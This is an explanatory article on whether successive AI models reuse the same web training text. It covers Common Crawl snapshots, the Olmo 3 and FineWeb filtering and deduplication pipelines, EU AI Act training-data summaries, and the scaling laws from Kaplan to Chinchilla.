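# Will future AI models keep training on the same web text as their predecessors?

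## How language models are trained on web text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it, most of it from the public web. Developers reuse many of the same pages from one model to the next, and one forecast is that this will continue as models grow.

Developers count text in tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and averages about 0.8 English words according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and "model size" means how many it has. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An optimization procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to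 make the token that actually followed more probable, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. Nobody labels the passages as true or false, so a model can learn a mistake that many pages share as readily as it learns a fact.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For pretraining, it is about 6 × parameters × tokens, because each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out the corrections. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the larger version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Building this base model took over 90 percent of the project's compute. The later stages, known as post-training, turn a base model into an assistant.

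A new model generation is a newly pretrained model. An update starts from the parameters of a model already trained on some text, so it is poor evidence of which text a developer would choose when starting over. Version numbers don't reliably distinguish the two. Google states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure required by European Union law, that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of an earlier model and that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash are based on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) that neither model is a fine-tune of an earlier one. If these statements are accurate, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are separate generations even though both version numbers begin with 5.

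### From web page to training text

Most open training corpora begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that has collected web pages since 2007 and lets anyone download them for free. It releases a new snapshot about once a month. By its own count, the October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Successive snapshots cover many of the same pages. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.10 billion pages, of which 479 million, a little under a quarter, had addresses that the crawler had never visited before. The Mozilla Foundation points out that the archive is neither the whole web nor a representative sample of it. Its operators deliberately leave in material such as hate speech so that researchers can study it. Publishers dispute how Common Crawl has treated their paywalls and removal requests.

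Large developers also run their own crawlers. OpenAI has GPTBot, Anthropic has ClaudeBot, and Google has several crawlers that also serve its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic use theirs to supplement Common Crawl. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl alongside pages that ClaudeBot gathered between March 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also names both Common Crawl and the company's own crawler.

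Commercial developers publish little about what happens to a page after that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, mentions deduplication and classification but gives no figures. *Olmo 3* documents each step, so its pipeline is the example used here. Suppose a gardener posted a page on pruning apple trees in 2015.

The crawler requests the page, receives the code a browser would use to display it, and stores that code with the date. It may well return in later years, leaving several copies of the same advice in the archive. An extraction program then pulls out the plain text, keeping the paragraphs on pruning and removing the menus, advertisements and page code.

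Fairly crude rules then discard addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or internal repetition. A small classifier predicts each page's language, and the *Olmo 3* pipeline keeps only English. Filtering by language alone removes a large share of documents. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a pipeline in which about 40 percent of Common Crawl documents pass as English, and that project built its corpus for other languages from the remaining 60 percent.

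Deduplication then takes three passes. The first computes a fingerprint of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. The second looks for near-copies, such as the gardener's article on another site with a different footer, and keeps the copy with the latest crawl date. The third cuts passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across documents, leaving at least one occurrence of each. Because the second pass keeps the latest near-copy, advice from 2015 can appear in the corpus with a 2024 crawl date, so crawl dates are weak evidence of the text's age when comparing corpora.

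A second classifier scores the pages that remain. Its makers trained it to distinguish examples of good text, mostly answers to questions and chatbot conversations, from ordinary web pages. They then sorted every page into one of 24 topics and one of 20 quality bands, which let them draw more heavily on the better bands and leave out much of the rest.

| Stage of the *Olmo 3* pipeline | Web documents left |
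|---|---|
| Collection of 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality selection and mixing | 3.15 billion |

About one fetched document in eighty reaches the model. Many of the discarded documents are copies, so a larger share of the distinct text survives. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes another English corpus built from Common Crawl snapshots of 2013 to 2024, reports 184.9 billion documents before exact copies were removed and 41.4 billion after, so each distinct text appeared between four and five times on average. A new snapshot can therefore add far less new text than its page count suggests.

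The last step is mixing, in which developers set the proportions of web text, code and other sources. *Olmo 3* reports training many tiny models of 30 million parameters on different mixtures, measuring how each performed, and fitting a formula to predict the best blend. The resulting mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76 percent are general web pages, 14 percent academic PDFs and 7 percent program code. The rest is mathematics and encyclopedias. Some sources are repeated. The code collection had 137 billion tokens but fills 409 billion in the mix, so the model trains on it about three times. The mix includes no separate collection of printed books, but Anthropic lists "acquired physical texts" among its sources.

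### The forecast as an argument

The forecast that future models will train on the same web text rests on four premises:

1. Coming model generations will be larger.
2. Larger models do best with more training tokens.
3. Only the public web can supply that many tokens.
4. Developers keep the text they already have and add to it.

If all four hold, the next model trains on much the same corpus as the last one, enlarged.

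Training compute grew by four orders of magnitude in the five years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, according to Villalobos and colleagues. More compute doesn't necessarily mean larger models, because a developer can use it for more parameters, more tokens or both. The fitted formulas known as scaling laws imply that the two should grow together, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often use more text than that because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3 70B was overtrained by a factor of ten. The demand for tokens could therefore keep rising with compute even if models stopped growing, so the argument would hold without its first premise.

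The third premise depends largely on quantities. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. *Olmo 3* describes drawing a training mix from a pool that contained 8.14 trillion tokens of general web text, compared with 972 billion from academic PDFs and under 4 billion from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. Every other public source in that pool is also much smaller than the web text. Private archives and synthetic data (text written by a model) are more serious rivals to web text. OpenAI and Anthropic already use both, but neither discloses how much.

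In support of the fourth premise, developers can reuse old text without collecting it again, and some pages that have since vanished from the web survive only in old snapshots. The *Olmo 3* project largely fits the premise. Its developers reused text already extracted for DCLM, an earlier open corpus, and ran their own extraction only on the snapshots DCLM lacked. They also reused a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. They retired some older collections, including a set of mathematical web pages, but the replacement for that set also consists of Common Crawl pages, processed differently. There is less evidence for commercial models. OpenAI dates the crawled data for GPT-6 Astra from about March 2013 to May 2026, which is consistent with keeping old text but does not show how much of the corpus is old.

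It matters whether the forecast holds, because each generation of models can relearn whatever the corpus contains, including its errors and gaps. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced one such error, the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy", to scans of two 1950s papers in which software had run two columns together. When given snippets of those papers, GPT-2 did not produce the phrase but GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The researchers identify Common Crawl as the most likely route into the training data, although some new scientific papers had also repeated the phrase by the time of the later models.

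Models also make the same errors in much larger tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. More accurate models agreed more, even across companies. Overlapping training text would produce this pattern, but the study did not test whether it was the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found similarly close agreement among the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with a mean correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. It lists shared web data, similar architectures and similar post-training as possible explanations but does not separate their effects. The wrong answers themselves may also be tempting,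 which *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives as part of its explanation for an 87 percent rate of matching wrong answers on legal questions. Shared errors limited the benefit of combining models in that study, where a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

The forecast could fail in three ways, each detectable from different evidence. One is that developers might drop the old text, because of stricter filters or legal pressure, or because a rewritten version trains better. The fourth premise would then be false, and searching a new corpus for old documents would show this.

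Developers might instead keep the old text but add so much other material that the old text becomes a small share of the mix. If the 4.5 trillion web tokens in the *Olmo 3* mix stayed the same while the whole mix grew to 45 trillion, their share would fall from 76 percent to 10 percent. A search for old documents would still find them all, so only figures on proportions could reveal this kind of failure.

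Alternatively, the corpus might stop growing while developers keep reusing it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expect models to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. After that, the prediction that developers will reuse the corpus could still hold, even though the prediction that it will grow would fail.

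## What counts as the same corpus, and what developers disclose

Two models can train on "the same web text" in four senses. Their corpora may come from the same source, contain the same documents, contain the same kind of text, or make up the same share of the training mix. A new corpus can match its predecessor in one sense and differ in another, so each kind of match needs its own evidence.

Google researchers built C4, an English corpus, from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. To test whether a newer snapshot would produce the same corpus, a developer could run the October 2026 snapshot through C4's filtering rules and compare the result with C4.

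| Sense of "same" | How to check it | C4 and its 2026 counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | Compare the archives and crawlers behind each corpus | Yes, both come from Common Crawl |
| Same documents | Search one corpus for copies of texts in the other | Only in part, since pages appear, change and vanish |
| Same kind of text | Compare genres, topics and quality | Largely, because the rules are identical, though the web itself has changed |
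| Same share of the mix | Compare the proportions in each model's final training mix | Impossible to tell from the two corpora alone |

Premise 4 of the forecast, that developers keep the text they have and add to it, is about documents. A particular error, such as the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", passes to the next model if the documents containing it stay in the training data. A general slant can pass on even when every page is new, if the new pages are of the same kind. Both matter less when such text makes up a smaller share of the training mix, because the model sees less of it.

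### From WebText to FineWeb

OpenAI built the best-known early corpus, WebText, for GPT-2, released in 2019, using pages linked on Reddit rather than Common Crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes WebText as the pages, excluding Wikipedia's, that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 "karma", the site's score for votes from other users. OpenAI thus used Reddit votes as its quality filter.

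GPT-3 followed in 2020 with a mixture of five sources. According to OpenAI's paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), 60 percent of the training text came from filtered Common Crawl pages, drawn from 41 monthly snapshots from 2016 to 2019. An enlarged version of WebText supplied 22 percent, two collections of books 8 percent each, and Wikipedia 3 percent. OpenAI did not weight the sources by size. The Common Crawl portion held 410 billion tokens and the enlarged WebText only 19 billion, so the 300 billion tokens of training covered less than half of the Common Crawl text but went through the WebText about three times.

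In this early succession, the corpus stayed the same in some senses but not others. OpenAI kept the older corpus and extended it, as premise 4 predicts, but its share of the web text and of the whole mix fell sharply because OpenAI added so much other text. The kind of text also carried over, because OpenAI chose which Common Crawl pages to keep using a classifier trained to recognize pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books. The Pile's developers, who built an open corpus in the same period, likewise used a classifier to discard Common Crawl pages that were unlike WebText. As a result, both corpora included pages that no Reddit user had linked to but that resembled the Reddit-linked pages in WebText.

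C4 relied on rules instead of a classifier. The rules kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and dropped pages that were too short or contained a curly bracket (a sign of program code), placeholder text or any word on a list of offensive terms. C4 drew on just one snapshot, but Meta still included it in the training mix for its first Llama model in 2023.

Later projects used far more of the archive. The second version of RedPajama, another open corpus, covers 84 snapshots. FineWeb, which Penedo and colleagues built at the company Hugging Face, covers the 96 that existed when they made it and contains 15 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* uses 104, up to the end of 2024. If both projects used every monthly snapshot available, as the dates suggest, FineWeb includes more than nine tenths of the snapshots used in *Olmo 3*. The number of documents the two corpora share depends on what the snapshots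 contain and how each project handles duplicates.

### How far the snapshots overlap

Common Crawl publishes two overlap statistics for pairs of snapshots, one for page addresses and one for page contents. Both are Jaccard similarities, meaning the number of items found in both snapshots divided by the number found in either. The overlap in contents is of the same order as the 1 percent error in the estimates.

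That figure can miss most of the repetition that matters for training, making every snapshot look almost entirely new. The statistic compares digests, which are fingerprints of the page as the crawler received it. If a site changes an advertisement or the date in a page's footer, the digest changes even if the article is identical.

Addresses also overlap little from one month to the next. *ClueWeb22* (2022), which describes a separate collection of ten billion web documents, compares the Common Crawl snapshots for July and August 2022. The two snapshots had few addresses in common but many domains (sites such as example.com). *ClueWeb22* interprets each snapshot as a sparse sample from much the same set of sites.

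In most months, the majority of pages in a Common Crawl snapshot come from addresses archived in some earlier snapshot, even though few of them were in the one just before. Common Crawl counted 850 million never-before-archived addresses among the 2.45 billion pages of December 2019 (35 percent), 960 million among 3.1 billion in January 2020 (31 percent), 1.4 billion among 2.64 billion in late 2020 (53 percent), and 1 billion among 3.15 billion in the summer of 2021 (32 percent). The share for June 2026 was 23 percent. However, an address does not reliably identify a document, because a newspaper's front page changes its text daily at the same address, and an old article can move to a new address unchanged.

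Sites last much longer than pages. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano of the Common Crawl Foundation study this in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), using a statistical model that treats the web as an urn. Each crawl draws a fraction *c* of the urn's contents. Between crawls, a fraction *α* of the contents survives and new items replace the rest. An item drawn in one crawl therefore has a *c* × *α*ⁿ chance of being drawn again *n* crawls later. If *c* were 0.5 and *α* were 0.9, the chance would be 45 percent for the next crawl and 17 percent for the tenth.

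When Paris and colleagues fitted this model to the domains in 51 snapshots from 2020 to 2025, the values of *c* and *α* that matched the overlap between pairs of snapshots did not match the growth in the total number of distinct domains. The two fits agreed much more closely once they divided the urn into a permanent core, which every crawl fetches in full, and a changing remainder. The core was about 40 percent of domains. In the German Academic Web, an archive of university sites for which they had page-level data, it was only about 6 percent of pages. A site can stay in the core for years while its owner replaces everything on it, but the two archives also differ in their crawlers and subject matter, so the contrast isn't a clean measurement of pages against sites. It is in line with what *ClueWeb22* reports.

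A European project has directly measured how much text recurs between web crawls. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) describe crawling the web in seven South Slavic languages in 2024, using nearly the same method as an earlier crawl in 2021 and 2022. They compared texts by their overlapping four-word sequences, so that texts could still match after small edits. On average, 82 percent of the texts in the newer corpora had no counterpart in the older ones, and about a fifth of the older texts reappeared.

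The paper attributes this to rapid turnover on the web, though part of the difference could also come from the second crawl missing pages that were still online. News makes up more than 70 percent of some of these corpora, and news sites add pages constantly, so a collection of reference works would probably change less. A much larger share of the second crawl also came from sites full of machine-generated or machine-translated pages, and the team removed the worst of the large sites by hand.

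### What FineWeb's deduplication revealed

Penedo and colleagues approached the same question from the other end, by removing near-copies from 96 snapshots and counting what was left. Their method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numbers, called hashes, from those runs. The hashes form 14 groups of eight, and the program treats two documents as near-copies if all eight hashes agree in at least one group. For two documents with a Jaccard similarity of *s* between their sets of five-word runs, the chance of this is

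1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 5 percent when *s* is 0.5, 77 percent when it is 0.75, and more than 99.9 percent when it is 0.9. The method therefore catches the article whose footer has changed, which a digest would miss.

After basic filtering, the snapshots held about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion, while removing them across all the snapshots together left only 4 trillion. So most of the text in a typical snapshot was a near-copy of text in another snapshot, and each distinct token appeared in five snapshots on average.

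Their figures for a snapshot from late 2013 allow a rough estimate of how much text recurs. The researchers worked from the newest snapshot to the oldest, so text from 2013 survived only if no later snapshot held a near-copy. About 31 billion tokens survived. They removed some 460 billion, which shrank to 171 billion once they took out the copies within that snapshot. Some of those 171 billion tokens may duplicate the surviving text, but even if 31 billion did, about 140 billion would have recurred in a later snapshot, which is over 80 percent of the 2013 snapshot's distinct text.

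This looks like the reverse of the South Slavic result, where about 80 percent of texts did not come back, but the two comparisons differ in more than language. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues looked for each old text in one later crawl. Penedo and colleagues looked in every later snapshot over ten years, so a text that recurred once in 2014 and never again would count as recurring. A developer who used only the latest snapshot would lose most old text, while one who used the whole archive would keep all of it, much of it in several copies.

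The researchers had expected that removing copies across snapshots would give the better corpus. To test this, they trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 350 billion tokens from each version. The model trained on the 4-trillion-token version did little better than one trained on text with all its copies, while the 20-trillion-token version matched RefinedWeb, a strong open corpus of the time. The reason seems to be that pages that last long enough for a crawler to find them repeatedly are better than pages it finds once. In the 2013 snapshot, a model trained on the text unique to that snapshot did worse than one trained on the text the program had removed, and the unique text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted passages.

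That gives developers a reason beyond convenience to keep old text. It also led Penedo and colleagues to leave copies from different snapshots in FineWeb, whereas the *Olmo 3* developers removed such copies from their pool. Suppose the 2015 article on pruning apple trees appears in thirty snapshots and passes every filter. FineWeb may then hold thirty copies, while the *Olmo 3* pool holds one before mixing. The article's weight could therefore differ by a factor of thirty, even though both corpora contain the same document from the same source.

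### The European Union's training summaries

Outsiders cannot run such comparisons on commercial models because the companies keep their corpora secret. The best current evidence comes from the summaries of training content that the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, while providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

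On the form, a provider ticks one of three size bands for its text. The lowest band ends at 1 billion tokens, the highest starts at 10 trillion, and the middle one covers everything in between. Similar bands cover images, audio and video. The figure is a total across all sources and stages of training, so it includes synthetic data and post-training data as well as web pages. The provider then describes its public and private datasets, its own crawling, user data, synthetic data and any other sources.

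The Commission instructs providers to name any public dataset that exceeds 3 percent of all the public datasets they used for that type of data, and to treat a filtered version of a collection as the same collection. Common Crawl could therefore shrink from most of a company's public data to 5 percent of it, or the company could filter it in a completely different way, and the company would still list it as "Common Crawl".

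OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra cover what the company describes as three separate models.

| Entry | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the EU market | December 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Over 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
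| Video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Named public dataset | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Own crawler | GPTBot | GPTBot | GPTBot |
| Period of crawled data | About 2018 to August 2025 | About 2018 to December 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Latest data of any kind | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
| Named models behind synthetic data | GPT-5, o-series and GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |

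The source is the same in all three. The crawl period for GPT-5.5 includes all of 2018 to August 2025, and the period for GPT-6 Astra includes all of GPT-5.5's. This is what we would expect if OpenAI keeps its old pages and adds new ones, but the dates don't show how much text comes from each year. A corpus with a handful of pages from 2018 and trillions of tokens from 2026 would have the same dates as one that drew evenly on every year.

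The start date of March 2013 precedes OpenAI's founding in 2015, so OpenAI must have obtained the earliest pages from somebody else. Common Crawl's monthly archives go back to 2013, but the form has a separate entry for such public datasets. OpenAI may have acquired another old crawl for GPT-6 Astra, or it may have counted Common Crawl's dates in this entry for the first time. In the second case, GPT-5.2 could also have trained on pages from 2013, and the change in dates would reflect a change in reporting, not in the corpus.

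Much of the remaining wording is identical across the summaries. OpenAI describes the text for all three models as a mixture of general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code and other text, and lists the same types of crawled site. The corpora may be similar in kind, but the matching descriptions are weak evidence of this, because they would fit almost any large corpus and a company can copy them from one form to another.

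Anthropic likewise puts the text for Claude Opus 5 in the top band, and it lists specialized datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face as well as Common Crawl. ClaudeBot, its own crawler, collected pages only from March 2024 to July 2026, so a page that disappeared from the web before March 2024 could have reached the model only through Common Crawl or another collection. Anthropic gives no dates for its Common Crawl text. The model went on sale in the EU on 23 July 2026, so the newest data was almost certainly used in the later stages of training and is not evidence about pretraining.

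Other companies disclose less about their sources. Google names no public dataset for Gemini 3 Pro and refers only to material from the educational, government, legal and research sectors. Under the rules, this could mean that no single dataset exceeded the 3 percent threshold, or that Google left the entry incomplete. For the crawling period, Google gives a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 but no start date.

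*Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (xAI, 2026) puts the model's text data in the top size band, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* identifies the company's own crawler. Kieran Maynard, who compiles the filings into a dataset, notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI reports using all six categories of source. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, he also places Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in the top text band. SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, is in the same band. Maynard points out that because the band has no upper limit, it cannot distinguish a corpus of 12 trillion tokens from one of 50 trillion. It therefore can't show whether corpora are growing between generations, which is the other half of premise 4.

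### How much the disclosures leave out

The most systematic study of the summaries is *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) at Trinity College Dublin. They drew up 242 metrics for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it), and applied them to the five summaries they could find in January 2026.

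Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives them mostly C grades for transparency and C− to D for usefulness. Its central complaint is that most providers report using Common Crawl but do not identify the snapshots, so nobody can look up which pages a model might have been trained on. The lab also found no provider that listed the sites its crawler had visited.

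The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later counted 80 summaries and 46 models that still lack one. All three OpenAI summaries received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. In the same order, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark each received C and D+, Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C, and Grok 4.5 received C for both. DeepSeek-V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, received D+ for both. The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, received A and A+, so the form allows detail when a developer is willing to give it.

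These grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, and the companies have a defense on at least one point. The form calls for a list of the top 10 percent of crawled domains by amount of content, but the accompanying notice describes this requirement as a summary "in a summarised narrative form", which is roughly what OpenAI supplied. The companies have less of an excuse on snapshots, because a provider that used only part of a large public dataset must explain on the form how it chose that part.

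Even a fully completed form would not show the exact mix of sources, which the European Commission decided not to require in order to protect trade secrets. The AI Office may verify that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. No auditor compares the provider's statements with the corpus, although a company that made a false one would risk a fine.

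A California law, AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the period of collection and the dates the developer first used them in development. Those dates could reveal reuse if a company gave them for each dataset and each model. But the law accepts general descriptions, allows ranges for the amount of data, and doesn't require proportions either.

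### What this means for the fourth premise

There is strong evidence that successive corpora come from the same source. Open projects document it snapshot by snapshot. OpenAI names Common Crawl and its own crawler for three models in a row, and Anthropic also names Common Crawl. The evidence is incomplete because Google doesn't say where its web text comes from. Google has less need of a public archive because it has its own search crawlers, but its models could just as easily reuse old pages that Google collected itself.

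The case that developers reuse the same documents rests on open corpora and on incentives. GPT-3's developers kept WebText, the *Olmo 3* developers reused text from DCLM, and the FineWeb experiments indicate that long-lived text is worth keeping. OpenAI's nested dates are consistent with this practice but don't establish it. Commercial developers would have to change their habits markedly to discard trillions of tokens they already hold, so premise 4 is probably true of them in this sense. How many of the old documents they keep after each new round of filtering is unknown.

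Future corpora will probably contain similar kinds of text, but this similarity is less stable. Developers have repeatedly chosen new pages for their resemblance to old ones, which makes each corpus more like its predecessor, while the growth of machine-written pages makes it less so. No commercial disclosure gives the share of older text in the training mix. The one early case with published mixture weights suggests that this share declines, since GPT-3's training mix included GPT-2's text at a weight of 22 percent.

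## Why larger models need more data

A developer who keeps an old corpus has reason to enlarge it only if more text would improve the next model. The forecast assumes that it would, because future models will be larger and will do best with more tokens. The evidence that larger models need more tokens comes mainly from scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. Researchers fit these laws to many small, cheap training runs, then use them to plan a large run that they can afford only once.

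The error in these formulas is the loss. Researchers measure it by running a model on text it has not seen before and averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14 percent per token. A model that assigned a probability of 100 percent to every token that came next would have a loss of 0.

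### Dividing a compute budget

Developers usually know in advance how many chips they will have and for how long. The makers of a Korean model, for example, had 512 chips for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). They calculated how many operations that allowed and designed the model to fit. With training compute fixed, developers who choose a larger model must train it on fewer tokens, so they have to decide how to balance model size against the amount of data.

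In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on the enlarged version of WebText that OpenAI also used for GPT-3. They found that the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of compute, and the best amount of data as only the 0.27 power. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore build a model more than five times as large but train it on less than twice as many tokens.

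The large models that followed fit this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, yet their developers trained all three on 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. If the advice had held up, the forecast would be much weaker, because even a far larger model would need only a little more text than its predecessor.

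Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the earlier estimate of how best to divide compute between model size and data. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best division in three ways: from the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute, from comparisons of different-sized models at nine fixed levels of compute, and from a single formula fitted to all the final losses. The three methods found that the best amount of data grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54, about twice the earlier exponent. Model size and data should therefore grow roughly in step.

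Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. Developers lower it during training, and a model does best if the rate reaches its minimum just as the text runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than they would have been in a short run with its own schedule. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need more text than they did, which made the need for text seem to grow more slowly with the budget than it does. Many of the models in the Kaplan study also had fewer than 100 million parameters, too few to extrapolate from safely.

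### The loss formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has three terms:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters on the right are constants that the researchers estimate from their runs.

*E* is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. Many place names could follow "my sister lives in", and no amount of training reveals which one the writer chose. *A*/*N*ᵅ is the loss due to the model's limited size. It shrinks as the model grows, because a model with more parameters can represent more of the patterns in the text. *B*/*D*ᵝ is the loss due to limited data, and it shrinks as the model trains on more tokens. If only the model grows, *B*/*D*ᵝ stays the same and makes up more and more of the avoidable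 loss.

The constants in the 2022 paper turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from a chart in the paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the color. They found that the published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the paper's other two methods pointed to about 20. The Hoffmann team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

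*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366

and it also gives a best ratio of around 20. Its constants carry wide margins of error, *B* especially, so the calculations below are illustrations and not precise predictions.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. The two rows on loss in the table give the corrected formula's results for each model.

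| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Score on BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

A shortage of text harmed Gopher's performance more than twice as much as a shortage of parameters did. For Chinchilla, the two effects are almost equal, which is roughly optimal because extra computation would help about as much whether the developer used it for more text or more parameters. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 exam subjects and lower in four. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained on more text is also more likely to have seen the test material, and they gave less weight to the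 tests where this seemed most likely. They had only these two runs to compare at large scale.

DeepMind got the extra tokens for the first model built to this rule by drawing more heavily on MassiveText, the collection it had used for the model's predecessor, Gopher. It mixed the collection's parts in slightly different proportions.

Larger models need more data to make efficient use of compute. They need less text than small models to reach the same loss, because they learn more from each token, as Kaplan and colleagues also found. The corrected formula implies that a model with 2.2 trillion parameters could have matched Chinchilla using Gopher's 300 billion tokens, but training it would have taken nearly seven times as much compute as Chinchilla. Adding data therefore improves a large model with less compute than adding parameters does, but a developer who runs short of text can still make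 progress by using more compute.

### A worked example

Two approximations are enough to estimate how much text a given amount of compute calls for. Training compute is *C* = 6*ND*, and the best amount of data is *D* = 20*N*. Putting the second into the first gives *C* = 120*N*², so

*N* = √(*C*/120) and *D* = 20 × √(*C*/120)

For Chinchilla's compute of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, this gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, close to the real model. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations for pretraining. Dividing by 120 gives about 4.2 × 10²⁴, and the square root of that is about 2.0 × 10¹², so the best model would have about 2 trillion parameters and train on about 41 trillion tokens.

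Tokens and parameters should each grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times as many of each. The exponents from Kaplan and colleagues would have implied only about three and a half times the tokens.

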